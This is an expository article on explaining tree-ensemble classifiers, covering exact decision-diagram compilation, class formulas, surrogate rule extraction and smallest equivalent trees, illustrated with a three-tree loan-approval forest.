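# Global, class-level and per-prediction explanations of tree ensembles

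## Tree ensembles and the three questions asked of them

A tree ensemble is a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees. A classifier is a function that takes the features of a case, such as an applicant's income or the length of a petal, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. The two common kinds of ensemble are random forests, in which the trees vote, and boosted trees, in which each tree gives a score and the model adds the scores. Both kinds often outperform deep neural networks on tabular data, as Murtovi (2025) notes in *Compilation-Based Explainability of Tree Ensembles*. However, a person can rarely see why an ensemble produced a given output, which matters when the output is a diagnosis or the refusal of a loan.

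Someone explaining a tree ensemble may want to know what the whole model computes, which cases it assigns to a particular class, or why it classified one case as it did. A reader can answer all three questions at once from a single tree, but not from an ensemble, because of how it combines its trees.

### Reading one tree

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. Each test, or predicate, concerns one feature, such as "income is at least 50". Classification starts at the top of the tree, the root, and follows the branch for each answer to the next predicate until it reaches a leaf, which is labelled with a class. The predicates tested along the way and their answers form the case's path.

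A small tree for loan applications might test income, in thousands, and debt, as a percentage. If income is at least 50, the tree approves the application. Otherwise, it tests whether debt is under 40. If so, it refers the application to a human, and if not, it refuses it. An applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 50 fails both tests and is refused. Those two test results fully explain the refusal, because the tree refuses everyone who fails both tests.

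Each input reaches exactly one leaf, so the paths divide up all possible applicants without gaps or overlaps. One can therefore rewrite the tree as a set of if-then rules, one per leaf, as Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models*. *Forest GUMP* (Murtovi, Bainczyk and colleagues, 2023), which presents a web tool for explaining forests, calls single trees white-box models because a person can easily follow the computation from root to leaf, even in a large tree. Understanding the whole tree is harder than following one path. Guidotti and colleagues warn that people cannot manage a tree that is too deep and wide, even if it captures the logic of a model perfectly. The readability of even a single tree therefore depends on what the reader wants to know about it.

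### Many trees, one output

To build a random forest, a training algorithm grows each tree from its own random sample of the training data. The trees come out different and sometimes disagree. To classify an input x, the forest evaluates every tree separately and returns the class with the most votes. With trees T₁ to Tₙ, this means

f(x) = the class c for which Σᵢ [Tᵢ(x) = c] is largest,

where the bracket equals 1 if tree i outputs c and 0 if it does not. Ties need a rule of their own. Gossen and Steffen (2021), in *Algebraic aggregation of random forests*, where they merge whole forests into single diagrams, settle ties by a fixed order of precedence among the classes. The reason for voting at all is statistical: a single tree easily fits the accidents of its training sample, and a vote among many trees varies less.

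The loan tree above becomes Tree 1 of a three-tree forest, which also looks at years of employment.

| Tree | First test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | income at least 50 | approve | refer if debt is under 40, otherwise refuse |
| 2 | income under 30 | refuse | approve if debt is under 40, otherwise refer |
| 3 | debt at least 40 | refuse | approve if employment is at least 2 years, otherwise refer |

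The ensemble predicts the class that gets a majority of the votes. With three trees and three classes, the only possible tie is one vote each, and in that case the ensemble predicts "refer". For example, for an applicant with an income of 60, a debt of 60 and five years of employment, Tree 1 predicts "approve", Tree 2 predicts "refer" and Tree 3 predicts "refuse", so the application goes to a human.

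Two other applicants get unanimous votes. Ana has an income of 25, a debt of 60 and five years of employment. Tree 1 refuses her because her income is under 50 and her debt is at least 40, Tree 2 because her income is under 30, and Tree 3 because her debt is at least 40. Ben has an income of 60, a debt of 20 and also five years of employment. Tree 1 approves him on income alone, Tree 2 because his income is at least 30 and his debt is under 40, and Tree 3 because his debt is under 40 and he has worked for at least two years.

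Each of these paths explains one tree's vote, but not the forest's decision. Two refusals would have been enough to turn Ana down, so any one of the three votes was unnecessary, and there is no way to tell from the forest which one to ignore. The paths also overlap. All three trees test debt against 40, and Ben's "yes" to an income of at least 50 already rules out an income under 30. Trained forests can repeat tests too. In a three-tree forest that Murtovi and colleagues trained on the Iris dataset, a standard set of measurements of three flower species, every tree tests whether the petal is narrower than 1.65.

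A patient reader can sort this out by hand for three small trees, but real forests are much bigger. A 20-tree forest for the same flowers has 284 nodes, counting tests and leaves, and a 100-tree forest that Gossen and Steffen trained on breast cancer data has 55,172. By their count, classifying one case with the breast cancer forest takes about 1,300 steps on average, including reading the hundred votes. Each step is trivial, but a reader who follows them all ends up with a hundred paths and a tally.

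Reading the whole forest is even harder because the leaves combine. The three loan trees have three leaves each, which makes 27 combinations, and a fourth tree of the same size would make 81. Some combinations are impossible (nobody's income is both at least 50 and under 30), but identifying them takes additional work.

The leaves of boosted trees hold numbers instead of classes. The training algorithm adds one tree after another, and each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. When there are two classes, the model sums the outputs of all its trees and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. Many implementations first turn the total s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and compare that with 0.5, which is equivalent. In Murtovi's example, three trees return 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, so the total is 0.3, the probability is about 0.57, and the prediction is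 positive. When there are more than two classes, each class has its own series of trees, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. A single path therefore explains a prediction even less well in a boosted tree than in a voting tree. In the example, the path that ended in −0.2 counted against the outcome, and how much any path mattered depended on the outputs of all the other trees.

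For these reasons people call ensembles black boxes. Guidotti and colleagues use the term both when the observer does not know the model's internals and when the observer knows them but cannot interpret them. Ana is in the first situation and the lender is in the second, since anyone who holds the forest can look up every predicate in it. A method with access to the trees can work out exactly what they compute together, while a method that only feeds in cases and records the outputs can only estimate the outputs for cases it has not tried.

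### The three questions

Let X be the set of all possible inputs, C the set of classes, and f the function from X to C that the ensemble computes. In the loan example, X contains every combination of income, debt and employment, and C contains approve, refer and refuse.

A global explanation describes f itself and lets a person work out f(x) for every x in X. For the loan forest, the global question is what lending policy the three trees' combined votes produce for Ana, Ben and every other possible applicant.

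A class-level explanation takes one class c and describes the set {x ∈ X : f(x) = c}. For example, it might describe everyone the forest refuses, including Ana, or give a condition that holds for everyone it approves, including Ben, and for nobody else.

A per-prediction explanation shows why f(x) = c for one input x, for example why the forest predicts refusal for Ana or approval for Ben.

Gossen and Steffen state the requirements for an exact answer to each question. The global account must agree with the forest on every input. The class-level account, a logical formula, must be true of an input if and only if the forest assigns that input to class c. The per-prediction account must be a condition that x meets and that guarantees class c for every other input that meets it. This condition need not cover every input in class c, so an explanation of Ana's refusal may leave out applicants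 whom the forest refuses on other grounds, while a description of the class "refuse" must cover them all. If the condition consists of the case's own feature values, and none can be removed without losing the guarantee, logicians call it a sufficient reason.

An exact explanation is easy to give but can be uninformative. The table of three trees is an exact description of f. "At least two trees refuse" is true of all the refused applicants, and "income 25, debt 60, employment 5 years" guarantees a refusal for anyone who matches Ana in every respect. The reader learns almost nothing from these answers. The definitions in the survey by Guidotti and colleagues therefore require an explanation to come from a "human-interpretable domain", such as decision trees or sets of rules. Most of the difficulty is in finding an answer that is both correct and in such a form.

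A single tree is easy to explain at all three levels. The tree itself is the global explanation, the paths ending in leaves marked c describe class c, and the path that x follows explains how x is classified. For example, a reader can see from Tree 1 alone that it refuses exactly those applicants whose income is under 50 and whose debt is at least 40. A forest has no single object that provides all three explanations unless someone constructs one.

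The questions still depend on each other in an ensemble. An exact global explanation contains the answer for every class, and exact answers for all the classes add up to a global explanation, because each input belongs to exactly one class. A per-prediction explanation covers only part of one class, possibly a small part. The questions differ in how much a person has to read and how much work it takes to produce the explanation.

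### Where the division comes from

Two of the questions get their technical names from a survey by Guidotti and colleagues of the scattered literature on neural networks, ensembles and other opaque models. The "model explanation problem" is to derive an interpretable predictor that mimics the black box everywhere, using the black box and a set of sample inputs. The "outcome explanation problem" is to derive an interpretable predictor for a given input x and read the reason for that one output from it. For example, Guidotti and colleagues suggest building a small decision tree from cases close to x and using the path x takes through it as the explanation.

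They also describe a "model inspection problem", which they place "somehow in the middle" of the other two. The task is to produce a picture or text that shows some particular property of the model, such as a plot of how the output responds when one feature varies. This differs from the class-level question because such a plot does not mark out the members of a class.

The class-level question came from a group at TU Dortmund whose first concern was speed. Gossen and Steffen's *Large Random Forests* (2019) combines a forest into one equivalent decision diagram, roughly a tree with its identical parts merged, so that classification takes fewer steps. The diagram also proved useful for explanation. Murtovi and colleagues credit what they call the "class characterization problem" to two later publications, Gossen, Margaria and Steffen's *Towards Explainability in Machine Learning* (2020) and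 a 2021 paper by Gossen and Steffen, which presents it as a "new notion". In the 2021 paper, Gossen and Steffen used it partly to obtain shorter explanations of single predictions, but they also saw a use for it in its own right. A classifier ordinarily predicts a product for a customer, but a marketing department may want to start with the product and find its customers.

The Dortmund group kept the survey's names for the other two problems but set a stricter standard. In the survey, a model explanation only has to imitate the black box, and its quality is measured by fidelity, the share of test cases on which the two agree. *Fairwashing* (2019), a paper on misleading explanations, uses both of the survey's definitions, and its example of a model explanation is a decision tree that approximates the black box well. Gossen and Steffen require an equivalent model. The looser standard makes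 sense for a survey that has to cover every kind of model, including those that outsiders can only query. It is less obviously right for a tree ensemble whose owner can inspect every threshold. But an exact equivalent with thousands of nodes may help a human reader less than a rough imitation with ten.

Other authors speak of "global" and "local" explanations. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) assigns model explanation to "global explainers" and outcome explanation to "local explainers". The terms are convenient but used loosely. Guidotti and colleagues count as a global explanation either a whole decision tree or a feature importance vector condensed from it, which lists how much each feature contributes. Suppose the vector for the loan forest put income at 0.5, debt at 0.4 and employment at 0.1. It would not show whether the forest approves Ben.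 Here, "global explanation" has the stricter meaning of an account of what the model computes for every possible input, which excludes a list of importances. A surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the ensemble, is an attempt at such an account, and its fidelity measures how close it comes.

"Local" is ambiguous in another way, since it can mean that an explanation concerns one case or that it holds only near that case. *Fairwashing* gives an example of an outcome explanation that is local in both senses, a linear model that approximates the black box near x. A condition that guarantees the class of x concerns one case but can also hold far from it. If a condition on debt alone were enough to explain Ana's refusal, it would also apply to a millionaire whose debt met it. "Per-prediction" avoids the ambiguity because it means only that the explanation concerns one case, however far beyond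 that case it holds.

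## Explaining the whole model: one exact diagram or a simpler imitation

One way to show the combined lending policy of the three loan trees is to work out their vote for every possible applicant and record the results in a single decision diagram. The alternative is to build a simpler model, such as a small tree or a short list of rules, that usually agrees with the forest.

### Adding trees together

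Gossen and Steffen work out the vote in advance. Their decision diagrams merge identical parts, so several branches can lead to the same node. Every path tests the predicates in the same order. Computer scientists have long used diagrams with the leaves "true" and "false" to represent logical functions, for example when they check circuits. *ADD-Lib* (Gossen, Murtovi and colleagues, 2019) describes a more general kind, the algebraic decision diagram, whose leaves can hold numbers, vectors or any other values that support calculation. Any operation on the leaf values also works on whole diagrams. For example, adding two diagrams produces a diagram that returns the sum of their outputs for every input.

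Gossen and Steffen use this addition to count votes. They first replace the class at each leaf with a vector that has one entry per class. For the loan forest, with the classes ordered approve, refer, refuse, "approve" becomes (1, 0, 0), "refer" becomes (0, 1, 0) and "refuse" becomes (0, 0, 1). They also rearrange each tree to follow the fixed order of predicates. Suppose this order is employment at least 2, income at least 30, debt under 40, income at least 50. Tree 1 tests whether income is at least 50 before it tests debt, so its diagram has to test debt first and then income on both branches.

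A program then adds the diagrams one at a time. It goes through two diagrams side by side, branching on whichever predicate comes earliest in the order, until it reaches a leaf in both and adds their vectors. For applicants with an income of at least 50 and a debt of at least 40, Tree 1 contributes (1, 0, 0) and Tree 2 contributes (0, 1, 0), for a sum of (1, 1, 0). Adding Tree 3 gives (1, 1, 1). With identical parts merged, the sum of all three trees has 13 tests and 9 leaves.

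Finally, the program takes the vote by replacing each vector with the class that has the most votes. Under the tie rule, (1, 1, 1) becomes "refer". Several vectors now become the same class. For example, (3, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all become "approve". As a result, the program can remove tests that lead to the same class either way and merge more parts of the diagram that have become identical. Twelve nodes remain: one test of employment, two of income against 30, four of debt, two of income against 50, and the three classes. The original trees had 15.

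Taking the vote earlier would give wrong answers, because the winners in two groups of trees do not determine the overall winner. Suppose one group of three trees votes 2 to 1 for approval and another votes 3 to 0 for refusal. Together they refuse by 4 to 2. If the first group votes 3 to 0 for approval and the second 2 to 1 for refusal, they approve by 4 to 2. In both cases the first group favours approval and the second refusal, but the outcomes differ. The program therefore has to keep the counts until it has added the last tree. According to Gossen and Steffen, nothing coarser than the counts would work. Keeping more detail, such as a list of which tree voted for which class, also works but makes the diagram bigger. For their three-tree Iris forest, the diagram has 108 nodes with such lists, 79 with counts and 64 after the vote.

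*An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees* (Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen, 2025) turns a forest into one equivalent tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Without any pruning, n trees with m leaves each would produce a tree with mⁿ leaves. To prevent that, the method keeps a running count of the votes along each branch and ends the branch once the remaining votes cannot change the result. In the loan forest, a branch on which Trees 1 and 2 both vote to refuse does not need Tree 3. The method also skips tests whose outcomes follow from earlier ones and reuses identical subtrees. It needs no fixed order of predicates and runs over ten times faster than Gossen and Steffen's method, but its results are slightly larger.

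### Removing paths that nobody can follow

The 12-node diagram still contains a path that no applicant can follow. It requires employment of at least two years, income under 30, debt under 40 and then income of at least 50. None of the three trees contains such a path. The path appears because the addition treats the two income tests as unrelated.

Murtovi and colleagues define the removal of such infeasible paths as a recursive rule. The program walks down the diagram from the root and carries a path condition K, which is the conjunction of all the answers so far. At the root, K is simply "true". At a node that tests predicate p, there are three cases:

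- If K implies p, the program deletes the test and continues with the yes-branch.
- If K implies that p is false, it deletes the test and continues with the no-branch.
- Otherwise it keeps the test, and continues into the yes-branch with "K and p" and into the no-branch with "K and not p".

On the path above, K contains "income under 30" when the program reaches the test "income at least 50". The answer can only be no, so the program deletes the test and links the debt test directly to "refer". That debt test is now identical to another one in the diagram, so the program merges them. This leaves 11 nodes (the eight tests in this table and the three classes).

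| Node | Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | employment at least 2 | go to 2 | go to 3 |
| 2 | income at least 30 | go to 4 | go to 6 |
| 3 | income at least 30 | go to 5 | go to 6 |
| 4 | debt under 40 | approve | go to 7 |
| 5 | debt under 40 | go to 8 | go to 7 |
| 6 | debt under 40 | refer | refuse |
| 7 | income at least 50 | refer | refuse |
| 8 | income at least 50 | approve | refer |

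Ana, with an income of 25 and a debt of 60, goes through nodes 1, 2 and 6 and gets a refusal. Ben goes through 1, 2 and 4 and gets an approval. A reader can also extract the whole policy from the diagram. If an applicant's debt is at least 40, the forest refers the application when income is at least 50 and refuses it otherwise. If debt is under 40, it approves incomes of at least 50 and refers incomes under 30. For incomes in between, it approves applicants with two years of employment and refers the rest. So the forest never refuses anyone with a debt under 40. That is hard to guess from the trees because Tree 2 refuses everyone with an income under 30, but when debt is under 40, neither of the other trees ever refuses the same applicant.

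Checking whether K implies p is easy for tests that compare one feature with a number. Murtovi and colleagues note that for other kinds of predicate it can be exponentially hard or even undecidable. The program can remove infeasible paths at any stage, but for large forests it must do so between additions to keep the intermediate diagrams from growing too big. They report that 100 trees are already "quite problematic" without this removal, but that they can handle 10,000 with it.

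Once the program removes infeasible paths, the same function can have more than one fully merged diagram, even for a fixed order of predicates. Adding the same trees in a different sequence can therefore produce a different diagram, and a computer can no longer check whether two forests are equivalent just by comparing their diagrams node by node. If the predicates were independent yes-or-no questions, each function would have exactly one such diagram for a given order, called its normal form.

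For example, among applicants with a debt of at least 40, the forest refers those with an income of at least 50 and refuses the rest. One correct diagram tests their income against 50 immediately. Another tests it against 30 first, refuses everyone below, and tests the rest against 50. Both diagrams respect the order, neither contains an infeasible path, and they agree on every real applicant. They differ only in the impossible case of an income both under 30 and at least 50, which the shorter diagram refers and the longer one refuses. Under the uniqueness theorem, the two income tests are independent, so the diagrams represent different functions, each with its own normal form. Gossen and Steffen compare this to the "don't care" entries used in simplifying logical formulas. Any output is acceptable for an input that never occurs, and each choice can lead to a different diagram.

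The final diagram depends on when the program removes infeasible paths. Murtovi and colleagues got two visibly different diagrams from one three-tree forest by removing these paths after each addition in one run and only at the end in the other. Gossen and Steffen prove that the result is always minimal, meaning that no further reduction of this kind is possible. It may still not be the smallest diagram. The longer of the two versions above meets this criterion because no path in it contains a question that earlier answers have settled, yet its test against 30 is unnecessary.

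The order of the predicates also affects the diagram's size. If the loan diagram tests debt first, then income against 30, then employment, then income against 50, the same steps give 9 nodes instead of 11. Programs look for a good order using trial and error and rules of thumb.

### Does an exact description explain anything?

The loan diagram is small enough to read as a policy. In a more realistic case, Murtovi and colleagues converted the 20-tree Iris forest, which has 284 nodes, into a diagram with 310 nodes and a longest path of 19 tests.

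Gossen and Steffen regard such a diagram as an "ideal form" of model explanation because it is equivalent to the forest and as easy to understand as an ordinary decision tree. Murtovi and colleagues are more guarded. They admit that their 310-node diagram is "still frightening", but argue that one can easily follow a given flower through it. This makes it better than the forest for looking up one answer at a time, but not for seeing how the model divides flowers with four measurements into three species, since the diagram is longer than the forest.

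Diagrams are also harder to read than trees in one respect. Several paths can lead to the same node, and a reader has to trace them all to learn when the node applies, whereas each node in a tree has only one path to it. For example, node 7 of the loan diagram applies to applicants with an income of at least 30 and a debt of at least 40, whatever their employment, but finding this out requires tracing two paths. A reader who prefers a tree can duplicate the shared parts, which turns the loan diagram's 11 nodes into 21.

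Some of the diagram's size comes from chance in training rather than from the flowers. When Murtovi and colleagues changed only the random seed, the number that starts off the random choices in training, the diagram ranged from 138 to 519 nodes, and the larger diagrams did not necessarily predict better. Someone who wants to learn about irises should therefore ignore much of this detail, but someone responsible for what a deployed model will do cannot, because a branch that exists by accident still classifies whatever reaches it. Whether a diagram of this size counts as an explanation depends on the reader's purpose. A reader who is checking a deployed model can have a computer do much of the reading.

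### What a computer can check

An exact diagram lets one check whether a condition on the inputs guarantees an outcome. Murtovi and colleagues reuse the rule for infeasible paths, except that K starts as the condition instead of "true". The program then deletes every path that no input meeting the condition can follow. If all the remaining leaves belong to permitted classes, the guarantee holds.

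To check that the loan forest never refuses anyone with a debt under 40, the program starts with K as "debt under 40". Every debt test then resolves to yes, and the only possible outcomes are "approve" and "refer". Suppose the lender also believes that nobody with an income of at least 30 and two years of employment is refused. This time a path to "refuse" remains, through a debt of at least 40 and an income under 50. Any applicant on that path, such as someone with an income of 40, a debt of 50 and five years of employment, is a counterexample.

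Murtovi and colleagues show in this way that a three-tree Iris forest never labels flowers with petals shorter than 5.3 and narrower than 1.67 as virginica, the third species. They also suggest testing how stable a classification is by using a small range around one flower's measurements as the condition. The remaining diagram then contains every change within that range that would alter the class. Other researchers had already answered such questions without a diagram, by translating the forest and the question into equations or logical formulas for a solver. Building the diagram takes a lot of computation, but it can then be used to answer many questions, and a reader can inspect the part that remains after a condition is applied.

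To compare two forests, the program similarly combines their diagrams leaf by leaf, as in addition, but writes "true" where the classes are equal and "false" where they differ. It then removes the infeasible paths, since disagreements on impossible inputs don't matter. If only "true" remains, the forests are equivalent. Otherwise, each path to "false" describes inputs on which they differ. Murtovi and colleagues used this to confirm that their two different-looking diagrams of one forest compute the same function, and to isolate what changes when a third tree is added to a forest of two.

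The lender can use the same check to see what would change if it dropped Trees 2 and 3 and used only Tree 1. Two groups of applicants would get a different answer. Those with an income of at least 50 and a debt of at least 40 would be approved instead of referred. Those with an income from 30 up to 50, a debt under 40 and at least two years of employment would be referred instead of approved. Everyone else would get the same answer.

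### Trees and rules that imitate the forest

Tree 1 is a crude surrogate for the loan forest. If only 4 in 100 applicants belong to the two groups above, its fidelity is 96%. This number depends on who applies, and it doesn't show that the disagreements all fall within two recognisable groups. Most methods for simplifying ensembles lose some fidelity in return for a short result, and they usually cannot describe where the disagreements are.

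The oldest of them trains a new tree on the ensemble's outputs. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) traces it to Leo Breiman and Nong Shang, who introduced "born-again" trees in 1996. They used the ensemble to create a data set, then built a single tree from it with an accuracy close to the ensemble's. The data set can be as large as needed because the ensemble can label any input. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) quotes the original formulation of the problem, which is to find the tree that best represents f(x), given a probability distribution on the inputs. The tree may therefore be wrong where the distribution puts few inputs. Later variants choose the sample points or the splits more cleverly, but Vidal and colleagues point out that none of them guarantees a tree that computes the same function as the ensemble.

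Hara and Hayashi (2017), in *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable*, merge the regions into which an ensemble divides its inputs. Each region is the overlap of one leaf from every tree, and the ensemble gives the same output throughout it. In their example, five trees produce about a thousand regions, which they replace with a handful of larger ones that give nearly the same outputs. They describe each large region by the probability, for every test in the ensemble, that an input in the region passes that test. The test is a condition of the region if the probability is 1, and its negation is a condition if the probability is 0. Otherwise, the test's threshold runs through the region, so the description can leave the test out. An iterative algorithm adjusts these probabilities and discards regions that are assigned too few data points. The resulting description is short because it ignores small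 regions, including any where the ensemble behaves differently.

A larger family of methods takes rules directly from the trees. Since each path is a rule, an ensemble provides thousands of candidates, and the work lies in choosing among them. Deng (2014), in *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees*, proceeds in these steps:

1. Collect the conditions from the paths of all the trees, down to some maximum depth.
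2. Give each condition the class that is most common among the training cases that meet it, and record how often it applies, how often it errs and how long it is.
3. Shorten each rule by deleting parts that barely affect its error. If a deletion raises the error from 0.1 to 0.104, a relative increase of 4%, the part goes. If the error doubles, the part stays.
4. Select a compact set of rules that do not duplicate each other, with a penalty for long ones.
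5. Arrange rules in a list by repeatedly picking the one with the lowest error on the cases not yet covered, and end with a default class for everything else.

Deng demonstrates the method on an invented game. A team of 10, chosen from 20 players, wins if it includes exactly one of players 1 and 2. A forest of 100 trees trained on 100 simulated games yielded 1,835 different conditions, many of which mentioned irrelevant players. The final list has three rules: the team wins with player 2 but not player 1, wins with player 1 but not player 2, and otherwise loses.

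This list describes the game exactly, but it may not describe the forest, because from step 2 onwards the method uses the training data and never the forest's vote. Deng has a good reason to reassign the classes, since each tree was trained on only a sample of the data and the class at its leaf may be unreliable. But where the forest is wrong, the rules may give the right answer and so hide the mistake. Deng's main experiment also compares the rule list's accuracy with that of an ordinary decision tree, and does not measure how well the list agrees with the forest.

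A rule taken from a forest can still misdescribe it. In the loan forest, one path in tree 2 gives the rule "if income is under 30, refuse". If most low earners in the training data were refused, this rule has a low error and may well reach the final list, even though the forest refers every low earner with a debt under 40.

Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, leave more of the selection to the user. They use answer set programming, in which a programmer states what a solution must look like and a solver searches for it. The candidate rules again take their conditions from the trees and their classes from the data. A user can ask, for example, for the most accurate set with one to five rules per class, no rule that covers less than 5% of cases, and no more than 30 conditions in total. One rule from a model of census data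 predicts an income above $50,000 for people aged 28 to 60 who work no more than 89 hours a week and had capital gains above about $7,000. If no rule applies to a case, the classifier returns the most common class in the training data.

Takemura and Inoue call the rules faithful to the model in one sense: each rule's combination of conditions occurs in at least one tree. The rule "if income is under 30, refuse" would qualify. They say the rules are heuristic, meant to mimic the model rather than be formally correct, and they measure fidelity separately.

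Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, observe that earlier work on tree ensembles compared methods by predictive performance and neglected fidelity, which is how closely the extracted rules agree with the ensemble. They trace this to two different aims. Rules meant to replace the ensemble with a readable model should be judged by their accuracy on new cases, while rules meant to help someone understand the ensemble should be judged by their fidelity. A rule list that outperforms its forest succeeds by the first standard but fails by the second to the extent that it differs from the forest.

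Agreement on outputs may not be enough. Bonasera and Carrizosa distinguish this external fidelity from internal fidelity, which is whether the surrogate reaches its outputs in a similar way. A common test of internal fidelity is whether both models rank the features in the same order of importance. If all the lender's applicants with long careers also had high incomes, a surrogate could replace income with length of employment and still agree with the forest on every case in the sample. It would misrepresent why the forest approves people, and it would fail on later applicants with long careers and low incomes.

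### The smallest exact tree

Vidal and colleagues borrow the name "born-again tree" from Breiman and Shang, whose tree only approximates the ensemble. Their own version must agree with the ensemble on every possible input. It must also be as small as possible, measured by depth, by number of leaves, or by depth with ties broken by number of leaves.

They start from the observation that an ensemble's thresholds cut the input space into boxes, or cells, within which its output cannot change. The loan forest has two thresholds for income and one each for debt and employment, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells. A region is any block of neighbouring cells that itself forms a box. The smallest possible depth D of a tree for a region R is

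D(R) is 0 if all cells in R have the same class. Otherwise, it is the minimum of 1 + max(D(A), D(B)) over all ways of cutting R at a threshold into parts A and B.

The algorithm applies this formula recursively to the whole space and its parts, and stores each result because the same region turns up many times. It uses bounds to avoid trying every cut. Infeasible paths, such as one that requires an income both under 30 and at least 50, never come up because no cell satisfies them.

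For the loan forest, a smallest equivalent tree has five tests and six leaves, with at most three tests on any path. It tests debt first. If debt is at least 40, it refers applicants with an income of at least 50 and refuses the rest. If debt is under 40, it tests employment. It then approves people with two or more years of employment if their income is at least 30, and newer employees if their income is at least 50. It refers everyone else. The tree computes the same function as the 11-node diagram, but a loan officer could remember it. The diagram had to test employment first, even for applicants whose employment makes no difference, while a tree can choose its next test separately on each branch.

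Finding the smallest tree that agrees exactly with the ensemble is NP-hard, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of features. Vidal and colleagues also offer a faster version that still agrees exactly but may return a larger tree.

The smallest exact tree can also be large. From forests of ten shallow trees with about 51 leaves in total, the algorithm produced trees of minimum depth with 567 leaves on average. Vidal and colleagues found that many of these leaves cover combinations of feature values that no training case had, and some cover impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man. The thresholds alone do not rule these out, because sex and pregnancy are separate features. They therefore pruned every split that had training cases on only one side, which left 33 leaves on average and hardly changed the accuracy on new cases.

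The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training case, because each case follows a branch that was kept, but it can disagree on other inputs. If the lender's training data contained no newer employees with an income of at least 50 and a debt under 40, pruning would delete the income test for newer employees, and the tree would refer all of them. A doctor in her first year of work, with an income of 90 and a debt of 20, would have to wait for a human decision, although the forest approves her.

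## Explaining one class against the rest

A class-level explanation describes which inputs a tree ensemble assigns to one class, without distinguishing among the other classes. For example, an employee who handles complaints about refused loans needs to know which applications the forest classifies as refused, but not how it separates approvals from referrals. An exact class-level explanation, called a class formula, is a logical formula that is true for the inputs in that class and no others.

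### Relabelling the diagram

Gossen and Steffen obtain the class formula from the decision diagram of the whole model by changing its leaves once more. For a chosen class c, their "class projection" replaces the label c′ at each leaf with

δ(c′) = true if c′ = c, and false otherwise.

The program then simplifies the diagram as before. It can now remove more nodes, because a test that only separated two of the other classes leads to "false" on both branches. These steps never add a node, so the class diagram is no bigger than the original.

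In the 11-node loan diagram, for example, node 8 tests income against 50 to separate approvals from referrals. If the chosen class is "refuse", both branches lead to "false", so the test is removed. This makes node 5 identical to node 4, which in turn makes node 3 identical to node 2. Both branches of the employment test at node 1 now lead to the same place, so that test is removed too. Six nodes are left: a test of income against 30, two tests of debt, a test of income against 50, and the leaves "true" and "false".

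The diagrams for the other two classes shrink less. The "approve" diagram has 8 nodes. The "refer" diagram has 10, because referral borders on both of the other outcomes and all eight tests still matter.

In Gossen and Steffen's three-tree Iris forest, the whole-model diagram has 50 nodes and the diagram for the species setosa has 15. The diagrams for all three species have fewer than 50 nodes combined. Murtovi and colleagues report a much bigger drop for their 20-tree forest, from 310 nodes to 10. Setosa flowers have far smaller petals than the other two species, so a few tests are enough to identify them, and most of the 310 nodes are needed only to distinguish versicolor from virginica.

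As with whole-model diagrams, the size of a one-class diagram is a poor indicator of its quality. When Murtovi and colleagues varied the random seed, one forest's diagram for a species had 3 nodes (a single test) and a prediction quality of 100%, while another forest's diagram for the same species had 40 nodes and a prediction quality of 33%.

### The loan forest's three formulas

To write a class diagram as a formula, one joins the answers along each path to "true" with "and", then joins the paths with "or". The refusal diagram has two such paths, and both require a debt of at least 40. One also requires an income under 30, and the other an income of at least 30 but under 50. Together they cover everyone with a debt of at least 40 and an income under 50, so the test against 30 is unnecessary.

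With the same tidying, the three class formulas are:

- Refuse: debt is at least 40 and income is under 50.
- Approve: debt is under 40, and either income is at least 50, or income is at least 30 and employment at least 2 years.
- Refer: everyone else.

"Everyone else" is useful only to a reader who has the other two formulas. Written out, it covers two different groups, since members of a class share a label but need not resemble each other. One group has a debt of at least 40 and an income of at least 50. The other has a debt under 40, an income under 50, and either an income under 30 or less than two years of employment.

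### What a missing feature proves

The refusal formula does not include employment, although the forest tests it. An auditor can therefore conclude that if two applicants have the same income and debt, the forest refuses both or neither, however long each has worked. Because the formula is exact, this holds for every possible applicant, which no number of trial applications could establish.

The forest still uses employment to choose between referral and approval. It refers an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 after one year in a job, and approves the same applicant after two. Employment may also affect who ends up without a loan, since a human decides the referred cases and may refuse an applicant for having just started work. And if people in new jobs tend to earn less, the forest will refuse more of them than of other applicants because of their income.

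A feature that is absent from an exact class formula cannot affect membership of the class, but a feature or test that is present may be superfluous, as the test of income against 30 was in the refusal diagram. To show that a feature matters, the auditor needs two possible applicants who differ only in that feature, only one of whom the forest refuses.

### Starting from the class

With a class formula, one can start with a class and find which cases belong to it. In the marketing example, where the classes are products, the formula for one product describes all the customers to whom the model would offer it. Murtovi and colleagues point to a 2015 patent by Hungar, Steffen and Margaria for such a process.

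The formula is more useful for finding customers who are not yet in a company's database, since the company can run the classifier on everyone who is. A lender that wants to advertise loans it is likely to approve could look for people with debts under 40 and incomes of at least 50, without running the forest on them. But the formula describes whom the model would match with a product, and these people may not want it.

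### Counting votes with a sorting network

Projection requires the diagram of the whole model and may then discard most of it. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) instead builds each class formula directly from the trees. The formulas are circuits, which combine statements about single features using "and" and "or" and can reuse parts. They treat a numerical feature as a choice between intervals. For example, income is under 30, from 30 up to 50, or at least 50, so contradictory answers about income cannot arise.

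The paths of a single tree directly give its formula for a class. Counting the votes is harder, and Ji and Darwiche use a sorting network to do it. The network is made of comparators, each of which sorts two values, arranged so that any n inputs come out in descending order. Each tree supplies one input, which is 1 if the tree votes for the class and 0 otherwise. The ones come out first, so output j is 1 exactly when at least j trees voted for the class.

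For zeros and ones, the larger of two values is their "or" and the smaller is their "and", so the network also works on formulas. Given formulas α and β, a comparator produces "α or β" and "α and β". The network's jth output is then a formula that is true whenever at least j trees vote for the class.

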